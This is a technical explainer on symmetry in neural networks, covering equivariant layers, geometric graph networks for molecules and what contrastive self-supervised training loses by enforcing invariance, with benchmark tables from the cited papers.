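*Vector Neurons* (Litany, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple equivariant network for three-dimensional shapes, which replaces each number in the network's features with a three-dimensional vector. C vectors form a matrix V with C rows and three columns, and a linear layer multiplies V on the left by a weight matrix W. This mixes the vectors with one another but never mixes their three coordinates. A rotation R multiplies V on the right, so W(VR) = (WV)R for every R. The layer has no bias, because a constant vector would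 not rotate with the input.

### Why ordinary nonlinearities fail

The ReLU is not equivariant when it acts on the coordinates of an arrow, as the earlier example of (1,1) showed.

No other function applied to each coordinate solves the problem. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* that an exactly rotation-equivariant network of this type can only be invariant. Roughly, a curved or kinked function applied to each coordinate is compatible only with matrices that reorder the coordinates and possibly flip signs. Rotations vary continuously, but these matrices can't change gradually from one to another, so every rotation must be represented by the identity. The theorem covers only exact equivariance with finite lists of features, so it does not rule out approximately equivariant networks.

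Researchers have therefore designed nonlinearities that treat an arrow as a whole:

- A norm nonlinearity changes an arrow's length and keeps its direction. With a threshold of 2, the arrow (3,4), of length 5, becomes (1.8,2.4), of length 3.
- A gated nonlinearity multiplies the arrow by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from scalar features. The number is the same in every pose, so the product still turns with the input. *3D Steerable CNNs* (2018) introduced this version.
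- A tensor product multiplies two features together. Two arrows, for instance, give a scalar (their dot product) and another arrow (their cross product).
- Litany and colleagues compute from the features both an arrow q and a second arrow k, and remove the part of q that points against k. With q = (−1,2) and k = (1,0), the result is (0,2). After an anticlockwise quarter-turn, q = (−2,−1) and k = (0,1), and the result is (−2,0), as equivariance requires.

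A network can also convert steerable features into values at sample points on the group, apply an ordinary nonlinearity there and convert back, as *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) describes. For rotations in three dimensions, taking enough samples requires a lot of computation.

The choice affects test error. Weiler and Cesa compared 57 models with similar numbers of parameters on randomly rotated handwritten digits, using 12,000 images for training and 50,000 for testing. The table shows some of their average test errors. The ELU is a smooth variant of the ReLU.

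| Features | Nonlinearity | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | ELU | 2.87 |
| Regular, 4 rotations | ELU | 1.02 |
| Regular, 16 rotations | ELU | 0.82 |
| Steerable up to order 3, all rotations | Norm | 1.38 |
| Steerable up to order 3, all rotations | Gated | 1.04 |
| Scalars only, all rotations and reflections | ELU | 5.21 |

Gating worked better than the norm nonlinearity, but regular features with 16 rotations did better than either, even though the other two covered every angle. Weiler and Cesa attribute this to regular features being able to represent any function on the group. The scalar-only network did worst because its filters had to look the same from every direction. Regular features stopped improving at about eight to twelve rotations. These results are for flat images. Regular features are harder to use in three dimensions because, apart from groups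 of rotations about a single axis, with or without flips, the largest finite group of rotations has only 60 members.

A steerable network still needs an invariant step if its answer should not depend on pose. The lengths of the arrows are invariant, but keeping only the lengths discards the angles between the arrows. Litany and colleagues instead compute three further arrows, T, from the features V and use the product VTᵀ. Rotating the input by R turns V into VR and T into TR, so the product becomes VRRᵀTᵀ, which equals VTᵀ because R and Rᵀ cancel.

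### Computational cost

With regular features, each filter produces one map for every transformation in the group. Cohen and Welling's ordinary network for rotated digits had 20 maps per layer. To keep the number of weights the same, their equivariant version had ten filters per layer, each in four orientations, which makes 40 maps. A layer from 40 maps to 40 maps needs four times as many multiplications as one from 20 to 20. For a fixed number of weights, computation therefore grows in proportion to the size of the group, and Cohen and Welling note that listing every transformation may be infeasible for large groups.

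Steerable features avoid this, but their tensor products take a lot of computation. Features of all orders up to L contain (L + 1)² numbers, so multiplying two sets in every combination takes 81 products for L = 2 and 625 for L = 4. The network must then sort the products into scalars, vectors and higher orders. In *The Price of Freedom*, Xie, Daigavane and colleagues (2025) show that the total computation grows as L⁵, and that most of the faster alternatives, which scale as L³, save time by computing fewer kinds of product.

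The full product of two arrows has nine numbers: one for the dot product, three for the cross product and five for an order-2 feature. The Gaunt product treats each set of features as a function on a sphere and multiplies the two functions point by point. The result is the same in either order, but a cross product changes sign when its order is reversed, so the Gaunt product cannot contain one. Xie and colleagues tested networks with each product on eight block shapes, two of them mirror images of each other, in random orientations. Every network with the full product classified all eight correctly, but none with the Gaunt product could tell the mirror images apart. The researchers note that the effect on real datasets is unexplored.

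In their benchmarks, a version of the full product that skips the zeros needed the fewest arithmetic operations but took the longest, because it used the graphics processor poorly. However, the full product was the fastest relative to the number of different products it can express.

### Choosing the group

The designer has to choose the group before training, and a wrong choice can increase the error. In Weiler and Cesa's test, adding reflections to the 16 rotations raised the error on rotated digits from 0.82% to 1.65%, because the network could no longer use the difference between a digit and its mirror image, which is often not a real digit. The error fell to as low as 0.77% when only the early layers were equivariant to reflections. Small parts such as edges do occur in mirrored forms, even where whole digits do not. Some methods avoid the choice by learning from data how features transform.

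### Rotations on a pixel grid

Rotating a square image by 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel. Rotating it by 45 degrees puts most pixels between grid positions, so a program has to estimate the new values from neighbouring pixels. *REViT* (2026) attributes the equivariance errors of networks with eight rotations to this estimation. Models that divide an image into patches have the same problem. In *EquiVLA* (2026), a framework for robot control, only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees are exact. At other angles, 31–35% of patch positions fail to match in the worst cases, mostly near the edges, where rotated patches fall outside the grid.

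Further errors arise inside the network. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) traces some of them to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the grid reappears as a false coarse pattern. Both nonlinear layers and careless shrinking of the maps cause aliasing. In *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025), the error grew from layer to layer, and filtering out the fine detail before shrinking the maps reduced it. A finer grid can also help, depending on the interpolation method. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) finds that the error falls in proportion to the grid spacing with linear interpolation, but does not fall when values are copied from the nearest point.

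These errors are small compared with those at angles outside the built-in group. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) compares features of original and rotated images using a score that is zero for a perfect match. Estimating pixel values caused an error of about 0.0001. At other angles, the error peaked at 0.04 for a network with 16 built-in rotations and at 0.51 for one with none.

### Reading equivariant features

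Many analyses assume that similar inputs have nearby feature vectors. Equivariant features violate this assumption, because one object in two poses has two different vectors. The ring's features (2,−1,2,−3) and (−3,2,−1,2) come from the same object but are about 8.2 apart. The different object (3,1,1,0) has features (2,0,1,−3), which are only about 1.4 from the first vector, so a nearest-neighbour search would return the wrong object.

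Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, recommend measuring the distance between whole orbits:

d(z₁,z₂) = minimum over g of ‖z₁ − g z₂‖.

This is zero for the two poses above and still about 1.4 for the different object. Searching over the group for every comparison is slow, so they look for an invariant map that makes ordinary distances meaningful.

The first example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, trained on 80% of a set of about 130,000 small molecules. It describes each molecule by a list with one number per atom, in arbitrary order. Sorting the list removes only the order, since here the group contains every reordering. On the ring, where only shifts count, sorting would merge different objects. Sorting also preserves the orbit distance exactly. If two sorted lists have a ≤ b and c ≤ d in the same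 two places, swapping a and b increases the squared distance by 2(b − a)(d − c), which is never negative, so no reordering brings the lists closer.

Plots of the raw features showed no relation to the molecules' properties, but plots of the sorted features showed a clear one. Predictions of those properties from nearest neighbours were also consistently more accurate with sorted features than with raw features or common kinds of pooling. Hansen and colleagues then generated molecules along straight lines between pairs of other molecules. Across 10,000 such lines, adjacent molecules differed less when the line joined sorted features.

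For rotations no such simple map exists in general, so they use random invariant projections, which are linear layers with random weights that are invariant by construction. On features from a rotation-equivariant digit classifier, a plot of the raw features suggested little structure, while a plot of the projected features separated the digits clearly. The projection also improved a nearest-neighbour classifier. However, it loses information. For one regular feature on the ring, every linear invariant is a multiple of the sum of its entries, and that filter's outputs, such as (2,−1,2,−3), sum to zero for any input. A useful projection therefore needs many features, or a nonlinearity applied first.

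Ordinary networks that learn about rotation from augmented data have the same problem. Hansen and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on rotated digits and plotted the features from an intermediate layer. Upright test digits formed neat groups by class, but the groups blurred when the test digits were randomly rotated.

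## Why keep pose if the final answer ignores it?

If the right answer doesn't depend on pose, a complete invariant of the whole input loses nothing that matters. But networks build their answers from parts, and making each part invariant discards more information than making the whole input invariant, so it can still help to carry pose through the layers and discard it only at the end.

On a clock face without numerals, the hour hand and minute hand can each independently point up, right, down or left, giving 16 arrangements. Turning the whole face moves both hands together, so the arrangements form four orbits of four. The angle from the hour hand to the minute hand (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) identifies the orbit, so it is a complete invariant.

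Suppose a network detects each hand with its own filter. The hour-hand filter gives four numbers, one per orientation, such as (1,0,0,0) when the hand points up. The minute-hand filter gives (0,1,0,0) when its hand points right. Max-pooling each list separately gives 1 for both hands in all 16 arrangements, so the network can no longer distinguish the four different objects, one for each angle between the hands. A better invariant of each hand would not help, because only the pose of a single hand varies.

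Separate pooling discards the relative pose of the two hands, which stays the same when the whole face turns. A network can keep this relative pose by combining the lists before pooling. For each s from 0 to 3, it multiplies every entry of the first list by the entry s places further on in the second and adds up the products. The result is (0,1,0,0) for the arrangement above and its three turned versions, but different for the other three objects.

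The information lost grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts with four possible orientations each can form 4⁹ = 262,144 objects that are not rotations of one another, and pooling over each part's orientations separately gives them all the same representation.

### Recognising a whole from the poses of its parts

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) used this argument in *Transforming Auto-encoders* against the convolutional networks of the time. Those networks repeatedly kept only the strongest response in each small region, which made their features tolerant of small shifts but imprecise about position. Such a network may detect a nose and a mouth, but identifying a person also requires knowing their precise relative positions.

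A capsule is a group of units that outputs the probability that a part is present, which should be invariant, and the part's pose, which should be equivariant. Each part's pose then predicts the pose of the whole. Suppose the centre of a face lies three units above the mouth and one below the nose. A mouth at (10,4) predicts a face centred at (10,7), and so does a nose at (10,8). The predictions agree, so the parts form a face. A nose at (14,8) would predict (14,7), and the disagreement would rule out a face.

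For rotations and changes of size, the poses are matrices. If T_A and T_B are the poses of the mouth and nose, and T_AC and T_BC are their fixed relations to the face, then the face pose predicted from the mouth is T_A T_AC and the one predicted from the nose is T_B T_BC. Transforming the image by g multiplies both predictions by g on the left, so they agree after the transformation exactly when they agreed before it. Whether they agree is therefore invariant, but only because the predictions themselves are equivariant.

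The experiments in the 2011 paper covered only the first step, extracting poses from pixels, and did not test whether agreement between poses improves recognition. In one, 30 capsules learned to output positions that moved correctly with shifted handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that a capsule can't represent two copies of its part at once. In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), Kosiorek, Teh and Hinton built an unsupervised network that infers objects from their parts and learns by predicting the parts' poses.

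### Pooling early or late

Cohen and Welling tested how much early invariance hurts performance. They trained networks with seven convolutional layers on 10,000 images of randomly rotated handwritten digits, with another 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing.

| Network | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | 5.03 |
| Convolutions in four orientations, pooling over orientations after every layer | 3.21 |
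| Convolutions in four orientations, pooling over orientations only after the last layer | 2.28 |

Pooling over orientations after every layer keeps the position of each feature but loses its direction, as *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) explains. After the first layer, the network records where each edge is but not which way it runs. The second layer then can't determine whether two neighbouring edges are parallel or perpendicular.

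Using each filter in four orientations lowered the error by 1.82 points with early pooling, and keeping the orientations until the end lowered it by a further 0.93. About a third of the total gain therefore came from relative orientation. This estimate is rough because the late-pooling network also passed more maps between its layers, and Cohen and Welling trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

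Late pooling still discards some relative pose. The last step takes the maximum of each filter's four responses separately, as the clock example pooled each hand separately. *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) replaced this step with a two-dimensional Fourier transform that preserves the relative rotation between filters. The error fell from 2.28% to 2.00%, although the network had seven filters per layer instead of ten. *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) used a richer set of invariants at the same stage and reached an error of 1.62%. It lists 3.50% for an ordinary network with data augmentation. Probably no method can reach zero, because a rotated six can look like a nine.

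### What invariant messages can't distinguish

The same question arises for molecules. Many models treat a molecule as a graph whose nodes are atoms, with links between atoms that share a bond or lie within some cutoff distance. In each layer, every atom receives messages from its neighbours and updates its features, a scheme known as message passing. Invariant networks send only numbers that don't change when the molecule rotates, which they may compute from distances and angles. Equivariant networks also send vectors or higher-order features that rotate with the molecule.

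Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks*, compared invariant and equivariant networks using an idealised procedure based on the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a 1968 method for checking whether two graphs differ. The original test gives each node a colour according to its type. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours, and different combinations always produce different colours. If the two graphs' collections of colours ever differ, the graphs are different. If the colours stop changing before that happens, the test is inconclusive.

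The geometric version also gives each atom i a record gᵢ of the arrangement around it. Let cᵢ be its colour and xᵢⱼ the arrow that gives the relative position of i and its neighbour j. In each round,

gᵢ becomes (cᵢ, gᵢ, and the collection of all (cⱼ, gⱼ, xᵢⱼ) for neighbours j),

cᵢ becomes I(gᵢ),

where I is a complete invariant for rotations and reflections. Rotating the molecule rotates every arrow in every record, so the records are equivariant and the colours are invariant. After t rounds, a record contains the arrangement of everything within t links of the atom.

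The invariant version has no records:

cᵢ becomes I(cᵢ, and the collection of all (cⱼ, xᵢⱼ) for neighbours j).

Each atom still computes a complete invariant of its immediate surroundings but passes on only a colour. Joshi and colleagues proved that equivariant message-passing networks can distinguish no more graphs than the geometric test can, and that invariant networks can distinguish no more than the invariant test can.

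A chain of four identical atoms, a–b–c–d, can form a U or a Z. In both shapes the atoms lie in one plane of three-dimensional space, with a at (0,1), b at (0,0) and c at (1,0). Atom d is at (1,1) in the U and at (1,−1) in the Z. The ends are 1 unit apart in the U and about 2.24 units apart in the Z, so no rotation turns one into the other. Chemists call these forms cis and trans.

- With invariant messages, a and d each have one neighbour at distance 1 in both versions. The middle atoms each have two neighbours at distance 1, at a right angle. A half-turn around the b–c link maps c's surroundings in the U onto its surroundings in the Z. All the colours are therefore the same in both versions, however many rounds the test runs.
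- With equivariant messages, b sends c the arrow from b to a, which is (0,1). Atom c compares it with its own arrow to d, which is (0,1) in the U and (0,−1) in the Z. Their dot product is 1 in the U and −1 in the Z. Rotating the molecule turns both arrows, so the dot product doesn't change.

Joshi and colleagues proved that the invariant test can't distinguish two graphs, in any number of rounds, if they have the same links and every atom's immediate neighbourhood is the same in both up to rotation and reflection. They also proved that if the graphs first differ within k links of some atom, the geometric test distinguishes them in k rounds. Invariant message passing therefore can't determine some simple properties of a whole molecule, such as the volume of the box that encloses it, the atoms' distances from its centre, and the twist angle around a bond. In the example, every atom in the U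 is about 0.71 from the centre, while the atoms in the Z are either 0.5 or about 1.12 away.

### Experiments on chains

These theorems concern ideal procedures, and a trained network may fall short of them. Joshi and colleagues designed a test with longer chains, each with k atoms in a line and one more atom at each end. The two versions of a chain differ only in the relative direction of the end atoms. For k = 4, an atom near the middle needs three layers to receive information from both ends.

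Sverdlov and Dym (2024) ran this test on several published networks and their own equivariant network, EGenNet, in *On the Expressive Power of Sparse Geometric MPNNs*. The table gives average accuracy (%) over ten runs for k = 4, where chance is 50%.

| Network | Messages | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet, DimeNet and SphereNet | Invariant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
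| E-GNN | One arrow | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| GVP-GNN | Several arrows | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TFN | Up to order 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 85 |
| MACE | Up to order 2 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| EGenNet | Several arrows | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three invariant networks stayed at chance at every depth, as the theory predicts. But some equivariant networks needed more layers than the theory requires. This gap was much larger for k = 12, where seven layers should be enough. EGenNet solved the task with seven, but the other four equivariant networks were still at chance with nine. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the networks compress too much information into features of fixed size, because each atom sums its neighbours' messages in every layer. The problem was clearest in E-GNN, which gives each atom only one arrow.

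Arrows can also cancel. If an atom has four neighbours arranged as a cross, the arrows to them add up to zero, whichever way the cross is turned. Joshi and colleagues tested whether single layers could distinguish two orientations of a structure that looks the same after a fraction of a full turn. Layers with arrows scored 50% even on structures that repeat after a half-turn. Features of order 2 solved that case but failed when the structure repeated after a third of a turn. For ten-fold symmetry, order 5 failed and order 10, which takes 21 numbers per feature, worked. An equivariant layer can therefore also lose the relative pose of parts if the order of its features is too low.

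### Richer invariants

Relative pose is invariant, so a network can in principle use it without equivariant features, but the designer has to supply it. There are several ways to do this.

A network that uses only distances can't distinguish a regular hexagon from two separate equilateral triangles with the same side length, because every node has two neighbours at that distance. Angles solve this, since they are 120 degrees in the hexagon and 60 in the triangles. Harder cases need invariants of more atoms at a time. Joshi and colleagues tested single layers on pairs of neighbourhoods that only such invariants can distinguish. DimeNet, which uses distances and angles, failed on the pairs that angles can't separate. SphereNet, which combines four atoms at a time, distinguished one more pair but not the hardest. Equivariance alone gave no advantage, as E-GNN and TFN scored 50% on every pair.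 Only a version of MACE that combined five atoms at a time distinguished them all.

GemNet and ComENet compute twist angles, each defined by a chain of four atoms, in advance and use them as inputs. A simpler method is to link each atom to all atoms within two or three steps in the original graph. In the U and Z chains, a and d are three steps apart, so a three-step link gives the network the distance that differs. Sverdlov and Dym tested this on a pair of chains that differed only in the distance between atoms three steps apart. SchNet, which uses only distances, distinguished them with links of up to three steps. DimeNet and SphereNet needed links of up to two steps, because an angle and the two lengths beside it determine the distance between atoms two steps apart. EGenNet distinguished them with the original links.

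Sverdlov and Dym also proved which graphs need more than distances. Their result covers generic arrangements, which exclude rare coincidences such as two equal distances. With ideal update rules, a distance-only network can identify such an arrangement exactly when the link lengths fix the positions of all atoms, up to moving, rotating or reflecting the whole. A triangle meets this condition, but the chain of four atoms doesn't, because it can twist around its middle link. An ideal equivariant network can identify any generic arrangement whose graph is connected, and four layers are enough in three dimensions. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) describes this as the first such characterisation for graphs with few links, to the best of the author's knowledge.

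In three dimensions, a graph with five or more atoms can meet the condition for distance-only networks only if it stays connected after the removal of any three atoms. A hydrogen atom normally has one bond, so removing its neighbour cuts it off. The bond graph of methane, one carbon atom bonded to four hydrogens, therefore fails. If the original graph is connected, linking all atoms within four steps of each other always meets the condition.

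In a fully connected graph, every atom is linked to every other, so each atom's immediate neighbourhood is the whole molecule. A complete invariant of the neighbourhood is then a complete invariant of the molecule, and Joshi and colleagues proved that the invariant and geometric tests are equally powerful for such graphs. In the chain experiments, a version of SchNet that used all the distances scored 100% at every depth, for both k = 4 and k = 12.

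Sverdlov and Dym note that the invariant test assumes a complete invariant of each neighbourhood, while a network passing messages based only on distances is weaker. Such networks can't distinguish some pairs of different arrangements, even with all links present. These failures occur only in rare, non-generic arrangements, so they matter mainly for highly symmetric structures.

**Scalars for equivariant outputs.** The replies so far concern invariant answers. *Scalars are Universal*, a 2021 paper by Villar and colleagues, extends the argument to answers that rotate, such as forces. For rotations and reflections, every equivariant function h that takes arrows v₁, …, vₙ and returns an arrow has the form

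h(v₁, …, vₙ) = sum over t of fₜ · vₜ,

where each coefficient fₜ depends only on the dot products between the inputs. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the output had a component perpendicular to all the inputs. Reflecting space in that direction leaves the inputs unchanged, so the output can't change either. But the reflection reverses the perpendicular component, which must therefore be zero. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs.
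2. Choose the weights for one pose of the inputs. Transforming the inputs by g transforms the output by g, so the same weights work in every pose. The weights can therefore be invariant.
3. The dot products determine the inputs up to rotation and reflection, so any invariant weight is a function of the dot products.

For example, a network could predict the force on an atom by computing an invariant number for each other atom, using it to scale the arrow to that atom, and adding the results. If the prediction must respect rotations but not reflections, the formula also needs cross products.

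This result is consistent with the one about chains because the formula uses the dot products of all pairs of arrows, which requires access to the whole molecule at once. Joshi and colleagues point out that universality results of this kind concern fully connected graphs, while their theorems concern graphs with few links. The dot product that distinguishes the U and Z chains is between b's arrow to a and c's arrow to d, and no atom has both arrows if its neighbours send only scalars.

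In a protein, the backbone atoms of each amino acid define a set of axes, called a local frame. A network can express a neighbour's position and orientation in this frame, and so pass relative pose between neighbours as ordinary numbers. These numbers are invariant because the frame turns with the protein. This method works only where such frames are easy to define, and the geometric Weisfeiler-Leman results don't cover it.

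### When invariant layers are enough

Invariant layers are enough when the step that discards pose has access to all the parts whose relative poses matter. Joshi and colleagues therefore consider fully connected invariant networks practical for molecules with tens of atoms. A molecule of 30 atoms has only 435 pairs, while a structure of 5,000 atoms has about 12.5 million, compared with 50,000 links if each atom has 20 neighbours. For large structures they recommend equivariant layers, which can pass orientation along a small number of links. Precomputed features avoid many of the extra links, but the designer must decide beforehand which relations matter.

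On real molecules, the choice between invariant and equivariant messages doesn't predict accuracy well. Sverdlov and Dym compared errors on eight chemical properties from three datasets, using an earlier benchmark's results for existing models. DimeNet++, a later version of DimeNet that uses invariant messages, had lower errors than the equivariant network PaiNN on six of the eight. EGenNet had the lowest error on seven. Its lead was small on the largest dataset, but on the binding energy of catalysts (the energy difference between a catalyst's bound and unbound forms) its error was 0.32, compared with 1.45 for the next best single model.

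Greater power to distinguish molecules does not fully explain that lead, because EGenNet also beat more complex networks. Sverdlov and Dym found that atoms in these datasets rarely lie at the same distance from the centre of their molecule. Most of the molecules are therefore close to generic, and few are symmetric enough to require more complex features.

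## What is lost when a model is trained to ignore changes?

A designer who builds invariance into a network for molecules knows what the network will be used to predict. Many vision models instead learn invariance through self-supervised training, before anyone has chosen the tasks they will be used for.

### Pulling two copies together

Contrastive learning is the clearest case. Like other self-supervised methods for images, it starts from two altered copies of each photograph, called views. The usual alterations are random cropping, flipping, recolouring, greyscale conversion and blurring. An encoder network computes the features of each view. A small extra network, the projection head, turns these features into a vector of length 1, and researchers discard the head after training. Let q be the vector for one view, k⁺ the vector for the other view of the same photograph, and each k⁻ a vector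 from a different photograph. The loss for q is

L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + sum over k⁻ of exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ].

The dot product q·k⁺ is 1 when the two vectors are identical and gets smaller the more they differ. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences. With τ = 0.2 and a single other photograph with q·k⁻ = 0.1, if the two views have a similarity of 0.5, the fraction in brackets is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If their similarity is 0.9, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. Training therefore pulls the two views together and pushes other photographs away.

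The two views have different random colours, so any feature that depends on colour makes q and k⁺ less alike. The encoder can lower the loss by ignoring colour, and the same holds for every other alteration. The list of alterations determines which invariances the training encourages. Researchers can't simply drop colour changes from the list, because two crops of one photograph usually share a similar mix of colours, and the network could match them by that mix without recognising anything in them.

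The widely used methods SimCLR and MoCo work this way. Others, such as SimSiam and DINO, don't compare against other photographs but still train the model to produce similar outputs for the views.

A model loses nothing useful by ignoring a change if its task is fixed and the answer doesn't depend on that change. Higgins and colleagues object that a general system has to reuse its representation for many tasks, and nobody knows in advance which transformations it can safely ignore. For example, colour is rarely needed to tell a dog from a lorry, but it often helps to tell two species of bird apart.

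### Measuring the loss

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this loss in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They trained MoCo on about 125,000 photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained two linear probes on the frozen features, one to name the object and one to say which of four quarter-turns the program had applied. With MoCo's usual alterations, the rotation probe got 61.1% of the turns right, where chance is 25%. When they added random quarter-turns to the alterations, it got 43.3%, and object recognition fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

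In a further variant, both views of a photograph always had the same rotation. The loss then didn't reward the network for ignoring rotation, yet the probe still identified only 45.5% of rotations correctly. Training the network to match views with different rotations therefore can't be the whole cause of the drop.

Their remedy was to give the network several separate spaces of vectors, each with its own projection head on top of a shared encoder. Suppose the alterations are recolouring and rotation. For each photograph the program makes a reference view and three others:

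- one with new colours and a new rotation,
- one with new colours but the reference view's rotation,
- one with a new rotation but the reference view's colours.

In the first space, the loss pulls the reference view towards the view that differs from it in both rotation and colour, so this space should ignore both changes. In the second space, the loss pulls the reference towards the view with the same rotation and pushes it away from the other two, although they show the same photograph. This space has to record rotation and ignore colour. The third space has to record colour and ignore rotation, and the shared encoder has to supply information for all three.

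With this method, the features gave 65.2% accuracy on quarter-turns and 80.2% on objects. The table shows how well features from the different networks transferred to other datasets, measured by the percentage accuracy of linear classifiers.

| Training | 1,010 species (iNaturalist) | 200 bird species | 102 flower types, 10 examples each | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, recolouring | 36.2 | 36.7 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
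| Separate spaces, recolouring and rotation, encoder features | 44.0 | 39.6 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Separate spaces, recolouring and rotation, all spaces joined | 46.1 | 39.3 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

Most of the ten-point gain on iNaturalist came from the larger network and the extra alterations rather than the separate spaces. Xiao and colleagues trained a version of MoCo with as many heads as their own network and the same three alterations, including randomised texture. It reached 43.4%, against 45.9% for the separate spaces.

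A classifier that used only the fully invariant space scored 38.5% on iNaturalist and 78.5% on the 100 ImageNet classes. Adding the colour-sensitive space raised these scores by 4.4 and 1.2 percentage points. Some of each gain may come from having more features, but colour evidently matters more for distinguishing species than for distinguishing ordinary objects.

The harm from ignoring changes also varies between classes of one dataset. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (Zhang and Ma, 2022) reports that colour invariance helps with most ImageNet categories but harms the recognition of flowers, and that rotation invariance has the opposite effect. A quarter-turn changes the appearance of a car much more than that of a flower seen from above.

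### One transformation at a time

Dangovski and colleagues tested seven transformations, comparing features trained to be insensitive to each one with features trained to be sensitive to it. Their baseline was SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random cropping as the only alteration. They then combined cropping with one further transformation at a time. To make the features insensitive to it, they added it to the alterations. To make them sensitive to it, they trained the network to predict which version of it each image had undergone. They judged each network by assigning every test image the most common class among its nearest neighbours in the training set.

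Training the model to ignore horizontal flips or greyscale improved accuracy. Accuracy fell when the model learned to ignore quarter-turns, vertical flips, four levels of blur, colour inversion, or "jigsaws" that cut the image into four tiles and rearrange them. Making the model sensitive to any of this second group improved accuracy, most of all for quarter-turns.

Dangovski and colleagues observe that the transformations worth predicting disturb the natural state of the data. Photographs are usually upright, so a quarter-turn makes one look unusual, while a mirrored photograph still looks normal. Greyscale fits this rule less well, since most photographs have colour. Perhaps training the network to ignore greyscale conversion helps because it stops the network from matching views by colour alone.

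They then combined both kinds of training in one objective:

total loss = contrastive loss on the views + λ · average over g of [−log p(g)].

Here g is one of the four quarter-turns, and p(g) is the probability that a small predictor network assigns to g, given the encoder's features of the turned image. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. If the features were perfectly invariant, the predictor would give the same four probabilities for every turn, and the second term could not fall below log 4, about 1.39. The second term therefore favours features that change with rotation, while the first still favours invariance to the other alterations. Later methods, such as that of Lee and colleagues, replace the prediction task with an explicit equivariance penalty.

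The table compares the standard objective with the two ways of adding a further transformation. Photonic crystals are materials whose repeating structure controls light. The network had to predict their density of states, which describes how many light waves can exist in the material at each frequency.

| Data and measure | Baseline | Made insensitive | Made sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR, accuracy (%) | 92.0 | 86.3 | 94.1 |
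| CIFAR-10, SimSiam, accuracy (%) | 91.6 | 86.1 | 94.2 |
| Crystals with a centred shape, error (%) | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| Crystals with mirror symmetry, error (%) | 3.122 | 3.139 | 3.091 |

The further transformation was a quarter-turn for CIFAR-10 and the mirror-symmetric crystals, and a shift by half a cell for the centred shapes. On CIFAR-10, Dangovski and colleagues also tried making half the features sensitive to rotation and the other half insensitive. This scored 91.3% with SimCLR, below the baseline.

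The CIFAR-10 gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose quarter-turns by comparing transformations on the same test images. The gains were smaller on ImageNet. After 100 passes through the data, the combined objective raised linear-probe accuracy from 67.3% to 68.3% for SimCLR, from 68.1% to 68.6% for SimSiam and from 66.9% to 68.2% for Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method. After 800 passes, SimCLR rose from 71.9% to 72.5%. Predicting rotations took about 20% more computation.

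The crystal results are more surprising. Shifting or turning the repeating pattern does not change the density of states, so invariance is exactly correct for this task, but training for it still slightly increased the error. A complete invariant would have kept all the relevant information, but the contrastive loss does not guarantee completeness. Every shape in the first dataset is centred, so the network gains little by learning to ignore shifts that never occur. Predicting shifts probably forces it to record where the edges of the shape lie. The improvement on the centred shapes is only about as large as the variation between training sets. It was clearer with the encoder frozen and only the later layers trained, when the error fell from 1.237% to 1.165%.

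### Do alterations work by creating invariance?

Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that the explanation so far, that each alteration teaches the network to ignore something, is incomplete. Repeated brightening eventually turns any photograph white, so a network completely invariant to brightening would give every photograph the same features as a white image. If researchers wanted networks to ignore colour, they could convert every image to greyscale before training and testing, but they don't, because colour is useful.

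Tamkin and colleagues propose that altering images stops a network from learning one easy feature at the expense of others. They tested this with a second network that learned to alter images to make the matching task as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs with a shape, digits or letters drawn on top, and the features had to support recognising both the photographed object and the drawing. The learned alterations often made the drawing unreadable, which should make the features fail at recognising it if the network simply became invariant to whatever changed.

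When digits were drawn on the photographs, features trained with the learned alterations reached 69.3% accuracy on the photographs and 94.3% on the digits, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for SimCLR's standard alterations. With letters instead of digits, the learned alterations did slightly worse on the photographs (71.9% against 74.8%) and better on the letters (96.9% against 94.1%). On plain photographs, the standard alterations were ahead by 1.7 points, so the learned ones were not better in general.

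The formula for the loss suggests a mechanism. In the example above, once the two views have a similarity of 0.9, the fraction is 0.98 and little error remains to drive further learning. If the digit alone is enough to match the views, training puts little pressure on the network to learn about the photograph behind it. Spoiling the digit in some views restores that pressure, and the network still learns the digit from the views where it is intact. Tamkin and colleagues analysed a simple linear model and found that learning one feature quickly can suppress others, and that adding noise to the easiest feature can speed up the learning of the rest.

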